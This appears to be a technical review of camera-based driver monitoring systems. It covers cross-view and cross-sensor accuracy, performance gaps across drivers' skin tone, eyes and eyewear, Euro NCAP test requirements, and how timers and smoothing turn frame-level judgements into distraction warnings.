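
Training uses images in groups of three. The anchor, a, might show a driver texting, filmed by camera 1. The second image, sv, shows a different action, such as drinking, from the same view. The third, sa, shows the same action as the anchor, filmed by another camera. D is the straight-line distance between two lists of features, and the margin δ is 1.

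Action loss = Σ [δ + D(f̂a, f̂sa) − D(f̂a, f̂sv)]

View loss = Σ [δ + D(fa, fsv) − D(fa, fsa)]

The action loss falls when the two texting images move closer together and the texting and drinking images move apart. If the first distance is 3, the second is 2 and δ is 1, the loss is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. If training changes the distances to 1 and 4, the sum is −2. Triplet losses normally count negative values as zero, and the brackets presumably mean that here, since otherwise the constant δ would not affect training.

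The view loss does the reverse and groups images by camera. The two losses don't cancel out because the view loss acts on the features before the multiplication, where the view classifier needs to recognise the camera, and the action loss acts on the features after it. The total loss adds both to the cross-entropy losses for action and camera, with equal weights.

### Results on the missing camera

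Guessing among 22 actions would score about 4.5%.

| Camera left out of training | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 1, front left | 32.37% | 31.95% |
| 2, front | 62.51% | 49.19% |
| 3, front right | 50.99% | 19.39% |
| 4, right side | 11.29% | 8.63% |
| Average | 39.29% | 27.29% |

The front camera probably did best because the training cameras on either side of it show similar views, while the side camera has no such neighbours. Night images are harder overall, but the day and night recordings used partly different drivers and cars, so darkness may not explain the whole gap.

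On the side camera by day, the network mistook most actions for "looking left" or "reaching behind". An earlier version of the study with the same title (Bianco, Celona and Napoletano, 2024) includes a full breakdown of the errors. The network correctly labelled only 3% of normal-driving images from this camera, and labelled 51% as looking left and 28% as reaching behind. A warning system based on these labels would go off almost continuously. On camera 3 at night, by contrast, the network labelled many distracted drivers as driving normally, so a warning system would miss many distractions.

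Even the 11.29% accuracy probably slightly overstates what a developer could expect from a new camera. Celona and colleagues tested several weightings of the two triplet losses on this same side camera, and this was the best result. With the action loss at full weight and the view loss at half, accuracy was 5.68%, barely above guessing. A developer without labelled images from the new camera could not choose the weighting this way.

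They then tested the network trained on the three front cameras on three image sets filmed from the side. It scored 7.71% on AUC, 10.51% on EZZ2021 and 9.86% on State Farm, no better than guessing among the ten postures. In Zandamela's tests across the same three sets, where the camera stayed at the side, ResNet50 scored 16 to 36% and the method with keypoints 44 to 80%. The studies differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the change of viewpoint probably accounts for much of the gap in accuracy.

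### What the components add

Removing the view queries lowered average accuracy by 5.42 percentage points and removing the triplet losses lowered it by 6.94, so Celona and colleagues conclude that the triplet losses help more. But plain GhostNet, with neither component, averaged 21.58% over all eleven tests (eight with a missing camera and three on other image sets), only 5.18 points below the full network's 26.76%. The averages may not cover the same tests, but neither component seems to improve accuracy much without the other.

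The multiplication removes only part of the information about the camera. A simple classifier for identifying the camera from the features was 21 percentage points less accurate after the multiplication. If its accuracy beforehand was close to the 98.54% of the network's own view classifier, it remained far above the 33% expected from guessing among three cameras.

The smallest version of Swin Transformer did better than DBMNet on seven of the eight missing cameras. It reached 24.07% on the side camera by day, more than twice DBMNet's score, and averaged 29.55% over all eleven tests. But it has 28.3 million weights to DBMNet's 4.0 million, and needs 28 times as much computation per image. Celona and colleagues could not run it on a Coral board, on which DBMNet took 11.5 milliseconds per image. They call this relatively slow, although it is 87 images a second. A more powerful computer in the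 car would make the transformer practical, but 24% on the side camera is still far too low for a warning system. Celona and colleagues did not combine the transformer with their own training method, which would be a useful next test.

### From infrared to colour

A change of sensor seems much easier to correct than a change of viewpoint. *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System* (Bhalla, Hellert and Kasneci, 2025) describes video transformers trained on Drive&Act, a set of driver recordings from several cameras and sensors. In the first phase, the network learned from labelled near-infrared clips to produce similar features for the same action in three different views.

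In the second phase, the researchers added unlabelled colour clips. The network predicted the action in each colour clip, and the training program paired the clip with near-infrared clips of the predicted action. The program then calculated the correlation Cᵢⱼ between each feature i in the near-infrared clips and each feature j in the colour clips.

Adaptation loss = Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ², where the second sum covers only pairs with i ≠ j

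The first part of the loss is smaller when a feature behaves similarly in both kinds of image. A feature with a correlation of 0.6 adds 0.16 to the loss, and one with a correlation of 0.9 adds 0.01. The second part penalizes features that duplicate one another, and λ sets its weight. The table shows results for MViT, the better of the two transformers.

| Test clips | Trained on one infrared view | After both phases |
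|---|---|---|
| Infrared, original view | 88.95% | 89.42% |
| Colour, original view | 41.99% | 89.25% |
| Infrared, second view | 22.29% | 84.91% |
| Infrared, third view | 34.58% | 85.16% |
| Infrared, view left out of training | 21.71% | 38.92% |

Unlabelled colour clips were enough to close the accuracy gap between sensors. Accuracy also rose above 80% on the second and third views when training included labelled clips from those views, but it stayed below 40% on the view left out of training. When Bhalla and colleagues tested the network on infrared video from a different dataset, it scored only 24.94%.

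The colour result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a network trained on daytime images will work at night. The cameras in Drive&Act recorded the same people at the same time, so the test changes the sensor without making the cabin dark. Bhalla and colleagues also don't state that they used different drivers for training and testing, so the scores near 90% may be too high. *Hard Spatial Attention Framework for Driver Action Recognition* (2023) still describes accuracy on real night images as far from satisfactory.

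### Moving a network to another car model

| Remedy | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same camera place | Avoids most of the change in viewpoint | Limits the design of the dashboard; seats and cabins still differ |
| Record drivers in each new car | Trains and tests on the real view | Costs time and money for every model |
| Alter existing images (augmentation) | Almost free | Cannot show what the first camera did not record |
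| Generate synthetic images | Any camera place, light or seat position | May not look enough like real images |
| View-invariant training | May reduce the new data needed | Accuracy on new views is still low |

The most dependable remedy is to keep the camera at the same distance and angle to the driver's head. This may require different mounting positions in different vehicles, since a van's seat is higher than a sports car's. A system that uses only the face has an easier task than one that recognises whole-body actions, because it can find the face and crop the image around it. If the camera's angle is known, it can also convert gaze direction from the camera's coordinates to the car's.

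*Driver Distraction Detection with Deep Learning*, a student project with BMW by Kadrileev, Schuster and Both, classified head direction into six classes. Cropping around a detected face instead of the middle of the picture raised accuracy from 78% to 85% on BMW's videos, where the camera position was fixed, and from 35% to 78% on YouTube videos with varied camera positions. However, face detection often failed on noisy night images. Adding the YouTube videos to a later version lowered overall accuracy from 90% to 82%, which the students attributed mainly to the different camera angles.

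New recordings are the best way to handle the remaining differences. Bhalla and colleagues found that adding labelled clips from a camera view to the training data raised accuracy on that view by 50 to 63 percentage points, far more than view-invariant training achieved on a view without labelled clips. The recordings should include night driving, low sun and several backrest angles, and the test drivers should not appear in the training data.

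Augmentation is worth using for small shifts, such as a slightly rotated camera, but it cannot reveal what a frontal image doesn't show, such as a phone hidden behind the driver's hand. Celona and colleagues rotated their training images by up to 30°, distorted the perspective, changed the colours and erased random patches, and the network still scored only 11.29% on the side camera.

Synthetic images don't have that limitation, but there is less evidence for them. Feld and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 10,000 computer-generated depth images, in which each pixel records distance instead of brightness. The detector found people in real depth images from their driving simulator with an average precision of 88.6%. This is promising for locating a driver, but the test recording had only one person in it, and recognising a phone in a hand is harder.

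View-invariant training has improved, but not enough to replace new recordings. Lerch, Majer and colleagues (2026) also used Drive&Act in *Multi-modal Video Representation Alignment for Robust Self-supervised Driver Distraction Detection*. An older video network trained on one infrared view scored 72.90% on that view but averaged 9.40% on five others. Their own method keeps a pretrained colour network fixed. Without labels, it trains separate networks for infrared, depth and body keypoints to produce features similar to the colour network's, and to one another's, for the same moment. It then trains a single final layer on labelled infrared clips from one view. The method averaged 37.26% on the five other views but scored only 57.30% on the original one.

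Four competing alignment methods averaged about 33 to 37% on the new views, so the gain probably comes more from the large pretrained networks they share than from the particular loss. Published gains may not carry over to other tests. *Enhancing Cross-Dataset Performance of Distracted Driving Detection With Score-Softmax Classifier* (2023) reports that a modified final layer improves accuracy across image sets. When Celona and colleagues trained GhostNet with that method, it averaged 9.39% in their eleven tests, less than half the unmodified network's score.

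## Differences between drivers

Many research networks are less accurate for people with dark skin, but most of the evidence comes from images taken in visible light. Most production systems use near-infrared light, which reduces the differences between skin tones but doesn't remove them. No published independent audit appears to compare a production system's accuracy across groups of drivers, so people outside the industry don't know how large the remaining gaps are. The evidence is firmer that narrow eye openings and some coatings on glasses interfere with infrared eye tracking.

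### What each difference does to the image

| Difference | Effect on the image | Steps most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | Less light returns to the camera, so contrast may fall | Finding the face and its keypoints |
| Narrow eye opening | Fewer pixels between the lids, less visible iris | Eyelid closure, gaze |
| Old age | Lids may droop and pupils tend to be smaller | Eyelid closure, gaze |
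| Very short or tall driver | Unusual camera angle; the wheel may cover part of the face | Finding the face, head pose |
| Clear glasses | Reflections and rims; strong lenses change the eye's apparent size | Gaze, eyelid closure |
| Dark sunglasses | The eyes may disappear | Gaze, eyelid closure |
| Beard or mask | Hides the chin, mouth or nose | Finding the face, head pose, yawning |
| Hat or long fringe | Shades or covers the eyes | Finding the face, gaze |
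| Heavy eye make-up | Adds dark edges near the lids | Eyelid closure |

Sex matters mainly because it goes with differences in height, facial hair, make-up and hairstyle.

Eyelid opening varies too much between drivers for a fixed threshold to work reliably. Euro NCAP expects systems to handle openings from 6 to 12 mm in awake, attentive drivers. If the eye is 30 mm wide, the eye aspect ratio is 0.20 for a 6 mm opening and 0.40 for a 12 mm opening. A system that counts any ratio below 0.22 as closed would therefore treat a driver with a 6 mm opening as asleep for the whole journey. Measurement errors also have a larger effect on narrow openings. With a 120° lens, a 6 mm opening covers about 5 pixels, so misplacing one lid by one pixel changes the ratio by a fifth.

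A methods review, *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience*, reports that narrow eyes make eye tracking less accurate and less consistent, and that small pupils and downward-pointing lashes reduce accuracy. Infrared trackers also gave less consistent results for blue eyes than for brown. However, *Combining First-Person Video and Gaze-Tracking in Medical Simulation* lists dark irises among the features that interfere with tracking, so the effect of eye colour probably depends on the equipment.

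Glasses can interfere with eye tracking even when they look clear. Lacort-Beltrán, Alejandre and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Ophthalmic Lens Power and Treatments on Eye Tracking Performance*, tested 14 people with healthy eyes on a tracker that uses 850 nm light, a common wavelength in cars. Each person took the test with each of 12 lenses and once without a lens. A coating that blocks infrared cut the median share of usable frames from 97.5% to 73.1%. A basic anti-reflective coating cut it to 95.0%, and most other coatings made little difference.

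Strong prescription lenses mainly reduced accuracy. The median gaze error rose from 1.94° without a lens to 2.60° with a lens of +6 dioptres and 2.39° with one of −6. The researchers recalibrated the tracker for every lens, so the error could be larger in a car that doesn't recalibrate when a driver changes glasses. They also tested in a dark room, without the sunlight and reflections of a real cabin.

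### Skin tone in visible and near-infrared light

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs less light at longer wavelengths. *Melanin Bias in Cerebral fNIRS*, a simulation of optical brain sensors, models this absorption as proportional to the wavelength raised to the power −3.33. By that formula, melanin absorbs green light at 550 nm about 4.3 times as strongly as light at 850 nm, and about 6 times as strongly as light at 940 nm.

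*Quantitative optical property mapping of the periocular region* found that absorption and scattering in the skin around the eyes differed between skin types at short wavelengths but were similar from about 691 to 851 nm. However, *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* reports that more melanin also reduces how much near-infrared light skin reflects. In a brain-sensor simulation, sensitivity for dark skin was only 20.2% of that for light skin at 850 nm and 29.6% at 940 nm. Those percentages are for light that travels to the brain and back, so they do not apply to images of a face, but they are still a good reason not to assume that infrared cameras work equally well on all skin.

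The evidence from visible-light images covers the first steps of processing. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and Schiltz (2026) labelled the faces in 16,256 photographs by perceived ethnicity and sex, and found that detectors performed notably worse on Black people's faces. Leaving Black people out of the training images widened the gaps between groups more than leaving out any other ethnic group.

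Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, compared five gaze networks. They trained all five on the Gaze360 image set and tested them on both Gaze360 and GazeCapture. Neither set shows drivers. The table gives the mean error for each group, using the study's own labels.

| Network | Gaze360: Caucasian | Gaze360: Afro-American | GazeCapture: Caucasian | GazeCapture: Afro-American |
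|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8° | 10.7° | 16.8° | 21.2° |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4° | 11.8° | 18.1° | 19.7° |
| PureGaze | 10.7° | 12.3° | 16.4° | 18.6° |
| GazeTR | 10.2° | 11.7° | 19.5° | 20.0° |
| MCGaze | 10.3° | 11.7° | 40.8° | 37.7° |

The gaps on Gaze360, 0.8° to 1.5°, are small compared with the 4° margin between the road and a phone held above the wheel. On GazeCapture, CrossGaze's gap of 4.4° would exceed that margin, while MCGaze failed for everyone. Domain shift may therefore hurt some groups more than others. Akgül and colleagues report that most of these differences are statistically significant, but they treated each frame as independent evidence, which overstates the certainty.

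### Posture in 100 people

The best in-car comparison comes from Chun and colleagues, who tested their keypoint network, NADS-Net, on different groups. They filmed 100 people in 50 sessions, with infrared images at night. Of these people, 47 were women, 67 were white, 12 were Asian and 11 were Black. The table shows the share of body points that the network placed correctly in the 20 test sessions, with and without in-car images in its training.

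| Group or condition | General photographs only | With car images added |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 87% | 90% |
| Women | 81% | 88% |
| White | 86% | 89% |
| Black | 77% | 87% |
| Asian | 87% | 91% |
| Clear glasses | 83% | 89% |
| Sunglasses | 82% | 85% |
| Beard | 87% | 90% |
| Hat | 84% | 90% |
| Day | 86% | 89% |
| Night | 77% | 88% |

Adding images taken in the car to the training data cut the gap between white and Black participants from 9 points to 2, and the gap between men and women from 6 to 2. The added images came from a mostly white group, so training on the cabin and its light probably accounts for much of the improvement.

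Lighting also distorts the comparison by race, because 60% of the Black participants took part at night. If the same share of their test images came from night sessions, darkness alone would lower the first network's score for them to 0.4 × 86 + 0.6 × 77, or about 81%. That would explain roughly half of the difference between their 77% and the overall average of 84%. The test sessions may also have included only four or five Black participants, too few to separate the effect of skin tone from clothing, seat position or chance.

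After training on car images, the network scored lowest on drivers wearing sunglasses, perhaps because it relies on the face even to locate the wrists. Beards and hats made little difference to posture estimates, but they may still affect gaze or eyelid measurements.

### Sleepiness detection

Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2019), in *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms*, trained networks on three public image sets: NTHU-DDD, DROZY and CEW. Accuracy was between 85.3% and 98.7% on images held back from the same sets. They then tested the networks on 30,348 images of South African faces, taken from online videos. Accuracy fell to about 50% for networks trained on NTHU-DDD and DROZY, no better than guessing between awake and drowsy. Networks trained on CEW lost only a little accuracy.

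Skin tone is only one possible cause of the collapse. NTHU-DDD's training set has 18 people and DROZY has 14, while CEW has about 2,423, so the networks trained on NTHU-DDD and DROZY may simply have memorised a few faces. The online videos also differ from the training images in camera and lighting.

The researchers looked for a pattern in the errors without sorting people into racial categories. They reduced each face image to two numbers that capture the largest differences between the images, used these numbers to arrange similar faces next to one another in a grid, and coloured each face by the size of the network's error. The CEW network's errors clustered among the darker faces, even though its overall accuracy looked good. This is better evidence of a problem with skin tone than the collapse of the other two networks, but the study does not report error rates by group.

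In *The Dangers of Drowsiness Detection*, Grzelak and Brandao (2021) audited the sleepiness detector published with the UTA-RLDD videos. The detector uses the frequency, duration and amplitude of blinks and the speed at which the eyes reopen. Its published accuracy of 65.2% was too high because its developers had chosen the version that did best on the test videos. When Grzelak and Brandao chose the version by its training results instead, accuracy was 59.4%.

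| Group | People | Videos classified correctly | Slightly sleepy people labelled drowsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 10 | 66.7% | 20% |
| Non-white Hispanic | 5 | 66.7% | 20% |
| East Asian | 7 | 66.7% | 43% |
| Indo-Aryan and Dravidian | 30 | 56.7% | 66% |
| Middle Eastern | 8 | 50.0% | 88% |

The accuracy gaps could be due to chance. The Middle Eastern group has 24 videos and the Caucasian group 30, so the 95% margin around their 16.7-point difference is about 26 points, even if all the videos are treated as independent. The differences in the last column are harder to attribute to chance. The detector labelled 27 of the 38 slightly sleepy people in the bottom two groups as drowsy, compared with 6 of the 22 in the other groups. Drivers in the bottom two groups would get warnings at an earlier stage of sleepiness, but not false alarms while fully alert, since the detector labelled none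 of their alert videos as drowsy.

In Grzelak and Brandao's study, the detector was right for 70.4% of women's videos and 57.5% of men's, although only nine participants were women. The cause of this gap is uncertain. They found heavy facial hair, shaded eyes or dark skin in the videos of 24 men, and saw that men often touched their faces, which made the software miss blinks. Groups may also differ in how they rate their own sleepiness, in which case some of the gap would come from the labels.

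They also retrained the detector leaving out one group at a time. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 47.6% for East Asian participants, but rose from 50.0% to 62.5% for Middle Eastern participants and from 70.4% to 81.5% for women. They concluded that the detector generalised poorly to people unlike those in its training data, but these figures give only mixed support for that. With groups this small, a few videos can move the result in either direction.

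### Euro NCAP's list of driver variations

*The Eyes have it*, a presentation by the British vehicle-testing centre Thatcham Research, listed age, complexion, eye opening, make-up and face coverings as challenges for the coming ratings. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) now includes most of these as requirements. To earn points, a manufacturer must submit evidence that its system covers the full range.

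| Variation | Range | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 16–18 to 80 | Functional |
| Sex | Male and female | Functional |
| Height | Small woman (5th percentile) to large man (95th percentile) | Functional |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick types 1 to 6 | Functional |
| Eyelid opening | 6 to 12 mm | Functional |
| Light | 1 to 100,000 lux | Functional |
| Clear eyewear, including thick rims | Passes more than 70% of the camera's light | Functional |
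| Dark sunglasses | Pass less than 15% of the camera's light | Inform if not functional |
| Facial hair | Under 20 mm, and over 150 mm | Functional |
| Face mask | Protective mask over the airways | Functional |
| Hat, long fringe or thick eyelash make-up | Present | Inform if not functional |
| Hand on the wheel | At 12 o'clock | Inform if not functional |

"Functional" means that the system must still work. "Inform if not functional" means that it may stop working, but the car must then notify the driver within ten seconds and keep showing or repeating a visual message. Euro NCAP calls a system "non-functional" only when the whole system is lost. A system that loses eye tracking but still follows the head, for example, is "degraded". As the rules read, a system could therefore fail to detect any lizard movements by a driver in dark sunglasses, and the car would not have to notify the driver.

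The list omits eye colour, strong prescriptions and headscarves, and it stops at age 80. Glasses that pass between 15% and 70% of the camera's light fall into neither category, and an infrared-blocking coating could put clear-looking glasses in that range. The system only has to keep working while the driver talks. Manufacturers need only describe how eating, laughing or rubbing the eyes affects it.

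The Fitzpatrick scale is also a weak measure for this purpose. It classifies skin by how it burns or tans in ultraviolet light. *Effect of skin color on optical properties* notes that it is unreliable for darker skin and does not measure melanin. Euro NCAP allows other suitable scales, and directly measuring how much light the skin reflects at the camera's wavelength would be more relevant.

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests very small test groups for measuring true positive rates, including two people with skin of type 5 or 6 and one with an eyelid opening of 6 to 8 mm. It then calls only for an average rate across all participants, which can hide the fact that the system hardly works for one of them.

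Euro NCAP's spot checks do little to fill this gap. The test driver's attributes only have to fall within the listed ranges, so Euro NCAP can complete its checks without a driver who has dark skin or narrow eyes. In each test, the driver wears one accessory chosen at random from a cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses and a mask. General rules are no more specific. *From Review to Design* (Khana, Shariff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed EU data-protection law, the EU's AI Act and engineering standards, and concluded that none deals closely enough with the risks of monitoring people in cars.

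### Testing for unequal performance

A test should report both the true positive rate and the false alarm rate for each group, because either rate alone can be misleading. Suppose a system with a fixed eyelid threshold detects 90% of long eye closures in drivers with wide eyes and gives them one false alarm every 20 hours. In drivers with narrow eyes, it detects 98% but gives two false alarms an hour. Drivers with narrow eyes will probably switch it off, despite its higher detection rate for them.

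The number of drivers in each group limits what the test can establish. If the system fails for a share p of a group, the chance that it works for all n randomly chosen members is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten drivers, p is 1 − 0.74, or about 26%. A system that worked for all ten could still fail for about a quarter of the group they were drawn from.

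| Drivers tested, no failures | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Euro NCAP's guidance includes two test participants with dark skin. That is enough to reveal a system that fails for almost all drivers with dark skin, but not one that fails for half of them. The developer also has to define failure before the test, for instance as detecting fewer than 60% of a driver's long distractions.

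To compare two groups, the tester can draw drivers at random from each, allowing repeats, until each sample is as large as its group. The tester then calculates the difference between the samples' average rates and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the margin of error. Drawing each driver with all their images, rather than drawing single images, avoids the false certainty in Akgül and colleagues' tests. With fewer than about ten drivers in a group, the margin still tends to be too narrow.

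The report should name the group for which the system performs worst. But results for small groups vary most by chance, so one of them will often come last even if the system is equally accurate for everyone. With 12 independent groups and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one spurious difference is 46%. Testers should therefore check a poor result by testing new drivers from that group. They should also vary lighting and eyewear within every group, or they may repeat the problem in Chun and colleagues' data, where darkness and skin tone were correlated. Ahsani and Khalaj call for tests by skin tone, eyewear, head coverings and lighting, but report no such results for their own system.

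### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Record more varied drivers | Adds real examples of faces the network handles badly | Slow and expensive, especially with every camera position |
| Repeat or reweight existing images | Costs almost nothing | Adds no new people; results are inconsistent |
| Generate images | Cheap variety once the generator works | Needs real examples to start from; eyelids may look wrong |
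| Calibrate to each driver | Corrects stable differences, such as eyelid opening | Cannot recover hidden eyes; may learn from a tired driver |

Reweighting is worth trying because it takes little effort, but it doesn't reliably narrow the gaps between groups. Akgül and colleagues tried three versions: duplicating images from small groups, drawing them more often during training, and counting their errors more heavily. Drawing them more often cut PureGaze's error gap between Caucasian and Afro-American faces on Gaze360 from 1.5° to 0.7°, but about a third of that reduction came from larger errors for Caucasian faces. Duplicating images widened CrossGaze's gap from 0.8° to 1.5°. No method helped consistently, perhaps because repeating an image doesn't improve its poor contrast.

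Generated images can add new faces to the training data. In *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2019) trained one network to make awake faces look drowsy and drowsy faces look awake, and a second to detect the fakes. They found the faces on which their drowsiness detector did worst, trained it further on generated faces that resembled them, and repeated the process. (Their printed formula would favour faces the detector already gets right, presumably a misprint.) After seven rounds, accuracy on unseen test images was 91.6%, compared with about 61% for a detector trained only on the original data.

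The synthetic images probably account for only part of this gain. Ngxande and colleagues made them from a validation set to which they had added real African faces, and they did not test how much those faces would have helped on their own. The generator also produced blurry images when it changed closed eyes to open ones, which is a serious flaw in training data for an eyelid detector. The researchers concede that the method still needs real images from each group.

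Calibrating the system to each driver is the best remedy for differences in eyelid opening. The system can measure the driver's normal ratio of eyelid opening to eye width early in the drive and count the eye as closed when the ratio falls below, for example, half that value. The threshold would then be 0.10 for a driver with a 6 mm opening and 0.20 for one with a 12 mm opening. Euro NCAP allows time for this. A system has one minute of driving before it must start monitoring, and up to ten minutes at 50 km/h or more to learn what is normal before it must detect impairment.

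Calibration can go wrong if the driver is already tired at the start. If someone's eyes normally open 10 mm but only 7 mm when they set off after a night shift, the system will set its threshold at 3.5 mm instead of 5 mm and miss closures it should count. Limiting how far calibration can move the threshold would reduce this risk, but tight limits would again fail drivers with narrow eyes. Saved values from earlier drives would help more, but the car would have to recognise who is driving.

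Developers of a production system should first record more varied drivers with the car's own infrared camera, because the recordings can supply both training images and a separate group of test drivers. A reasonable target is at least 59 test drivers per important group, since no failures among 59 drivers would suggest a failure rate of at most about 5%. A random sample of 59 would include only about one driver from a group that makes up 2% of the population, so developers would have to recruit members of such a group deliberately.

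## Turning camera frames into warnings

Software that judges 25 frames a second makes 90,000 judgements an hour, but drivers look away long enough to deserve a warning only about once an hour. Timers filter out most brief errors but are much less effective against lasting ones, such as those caused by glare on a driver's glasses, and against long looks that are part of driving. A carmaker should therefore save audible warnings for long distractions that the camera measures clearly, and use weaker evidence to make automatic braking more sensitive.

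### Smoothing the judgements

Smoothing combines each new judgement with recent ones. The simplest method is a majority vote, in which the system uses the most common label from, say, the last 25 frames. An exponential moving average gives newer frames more weight:

Smoothed value = 0.1 × new probability + 0.9 × previous smoothed value

Suppose the network estimates the probability that the driver is holding a phone, and the system warns when the smoothed value reaches 0.75. One wrong frame with a probability of 1 raises the smoothed value from 0 to only 0.1, and three in a row raise it to 0.27. If the driver picks up a phone and every frame gives a probability of 1, the value passes 0.75 on the 14th frame, after 0.56 seconds. The system will also give a false warning if the network wrongly outputs a probability of 1 for that long.

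Ahsani and Khalaj's 17-label system uses a stricter rule. It warns only if the probability of the same behaviour is at least 0.75 in 20 consecutive frames, about a second. After a warning, it stays silent for a short time so that one long phone call doesn't trigger repeated alerts.

Requiring every frame to agree can delay warnings a lot, because a single doubtful frame restarts the count. If the network reaches 0.75 in 95% of frames during real phone use, and the frames are independent, the average wait for 20 in a row is 36 frames, or 1.8 seconds. If poor light cuts that share to 80%, the average wait rises to 21 seconds. A rule that needs only 16 of the last 20 frames has a 63% chance of triggering by the 20th frame, even when the share is 80%.

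### 900 wrong frames an hour

A network that processes 90,000 frames an hour and is wrong in 1% of them makes 900 errors in that hour. If each error set off a warning, the driver would get one every four seconds on average.

Warning only after several flagged frames in a row would solve the problem if errors were independent. The chance of three wrong frames in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, which gives about one false alarm every 11 hours. A full second of wrong frames would practically never happen.

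But errors come in runs, because whatever misled the network in one frame is usually still there a twenty-fifth of a second later. Let q be the chance that another wrong frame follows a wrong one. An average run then lasts 1 / (1 − q) frames, so 900 wrong frames form 900 × (1 − q) runs. The chance that a run lasts at least k frames is q^(k − 1), so a rule that requires k frames in a row gives:

False alarms per hour = 900 × (1 − q) × q^(k − 1)

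| Chance that another error follows (q) | Average run | 3 frames required | 1 second required | 3 seconds required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 frame | 0.09 an hour | Practically none | Practically none |
| 90% | 0.4 seconds | 73 an hour | 7.2 an hour | 0.04 an hour |
| 98% | 2 seconds | 17 an hour | 11 an hour | 4 an hour |

The network is wrong in 1% of frames in every row of the table. When the wrong frames come in short runs, waiting three seconds before issuing a warning removes nearly all false alarms. When the runs last two seconds on average, four false alarms an hour remain. Waiting longer would remove more of them, but it would also delay the warnings that drivers need.

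Ahsani and Khalaj's results are consistent with correlated errors. Without labels for look-alike gestures, their one-second rule cut false alerts from 108 to 33 an hour. If the errors had been independent, almost no false alerts would have remained. Many of the remaining errors must therefore have lasted a second or more, as they would if a driver rested a hand against an ear. Adding labels for look-alike gestures reduced the rate to 18 an hour, so a developer should find out what causes the long errors before lengthening the timer.

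### Timing looks away from the road

A single-look timer starts when the driver's gaze leaves the road and resets when it returns. Palao and colleagues explain that Euro NCAP started with single long looks because their link to crash risk is the best understood. Euro NCAP also covers repeated short looks, which eventually raise the risk too. To detect these, a system keeps a running total of the time spent looking away within the last 30 seconds. According to Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), this total resets only after the driver has watched the road for at least two seconds.

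Suppose a driver typing a message repeatedly looks at the phone for 2.5 seconds and then at the road for 0.5 seconds. The system has a 3.5-second timer that any glance at the road resets, and it limits total time looking away from the road to 10 seconds within 30 seconds.

| Time since the start | What has just ended | Single-look timer | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | Look at phone | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
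| 3.0 s | Look at road | 0 s | 2.5 s |
| 5.5 s | Look at phone | 2.5 s | 5.0 s |
| 8.5 s | Look at phone | 2.5 s | 7.5 s |
| 11.5 s | Look at phone | 2.5 s | 10.0 s |

The single-look timer never fires, but the running total reaches its limit after 11.5 seconds. By then, at 80 km/h, the car has travelled 256 metres, 222 of them while the driver was looking at the phone.

*Adaptive automation* describes an experiment in which automated driving was supposed to take over when the driver looked away from the screen showing the road. Some drivers switched between the road and another task so quickly that the software never counted enough time looking away to trigger the takeover.

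Labelling errors can also reset the timer that tracks how long a driver has looked away from the road. A 3.5-second look away covers about 88 frames. If the network wrongly labels 1% of them "eyes on road", and the errors are independent, 59% of such looks contain at least one wrong label. A timer that resets on a single frame would miss all of these. The system would prevent most of these failures if it ignored apparent looks at the road shorter than about 0.2 seconds.

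NHTSA lists several other rules, including one that adds up the time spent looking away within six seconds. AttenD, also on the list, uses a two-second buffer that drains while the driver looks away and refills while the driver looks at the road. The driver counts as distracted when the buffer is empty. A rule by Victor warns if the driver looks at the centre of the road less than 58% of the time over one minute. The table shows when each rule would fire if the driver had watched the road for the whole minute before and AttenD's buffer drained and refilled at the same speed.

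| Rule | 2.5 s away, 0.5 s back | 2.5 s away, 2 s back |
|---|---|---|
| One look of 3.5 s | Never | Never |
| 10 s in total within 30 s, reset by 2 s on the road | 11.5 s | Never |
| Two-second buffer | 2 s | 2 s |
| Under 58% of the last minute on the road | 30.2 s | 45.2 s |

The running total resets when the driver looks back at the road for two seconds, so a driver who looks back for exactly two seconds each time never gets a warning from it, despite looking away for more than half the journey. The buffer detects this pattern, but it also reacts to every two-second look at a touchscreen, so it would be very annoying if it triggered a chime.

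Euro NCAP's limits produce a tolerable number of warnings if the camera measures gaze well. Seeing Machines' paper summarises a 2023 study by Mulhall and colleagues, in which 20 healthcare workers drove to and from work for about two weeks in cars with a monitoring camera. In 169 hours of driving, the camera detected a long distraction every 1.1 hours on average and a short one every 4.8 hours, or about 1.1 events an hour altogether. Some of these detections may be errors. Most long distractions were lizard movements, in which the driver looks away mainly by moving the eyes rather than the head.

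### Mirrors, junctions and a second camera

A driver may look left for four seconds while waiting to pull out at a junction or while staring at a shop window. A camera that films only the driver records the same picture in both cases. More accurate gaze measurement can't separate them, because the difference lies outside the car.

Mirrors are easier in principle because their positions are known. But they are often close to things unrelated to driving, and Cheng and colleagues' network identified the rear-view mirror less accurately than any other zone. Seeing Machines points out that a system that can't tell these areas apart has to apply the three-second limit to all of them. Including looks at mirrors and other driving-related areas in the running total would almost triple the number of warnings, to about three an hour if the starting rate is 1.1. Seeing Machines has a commercial interest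 in this argument, but the closeness of mirrors to unrelated areas supports it.

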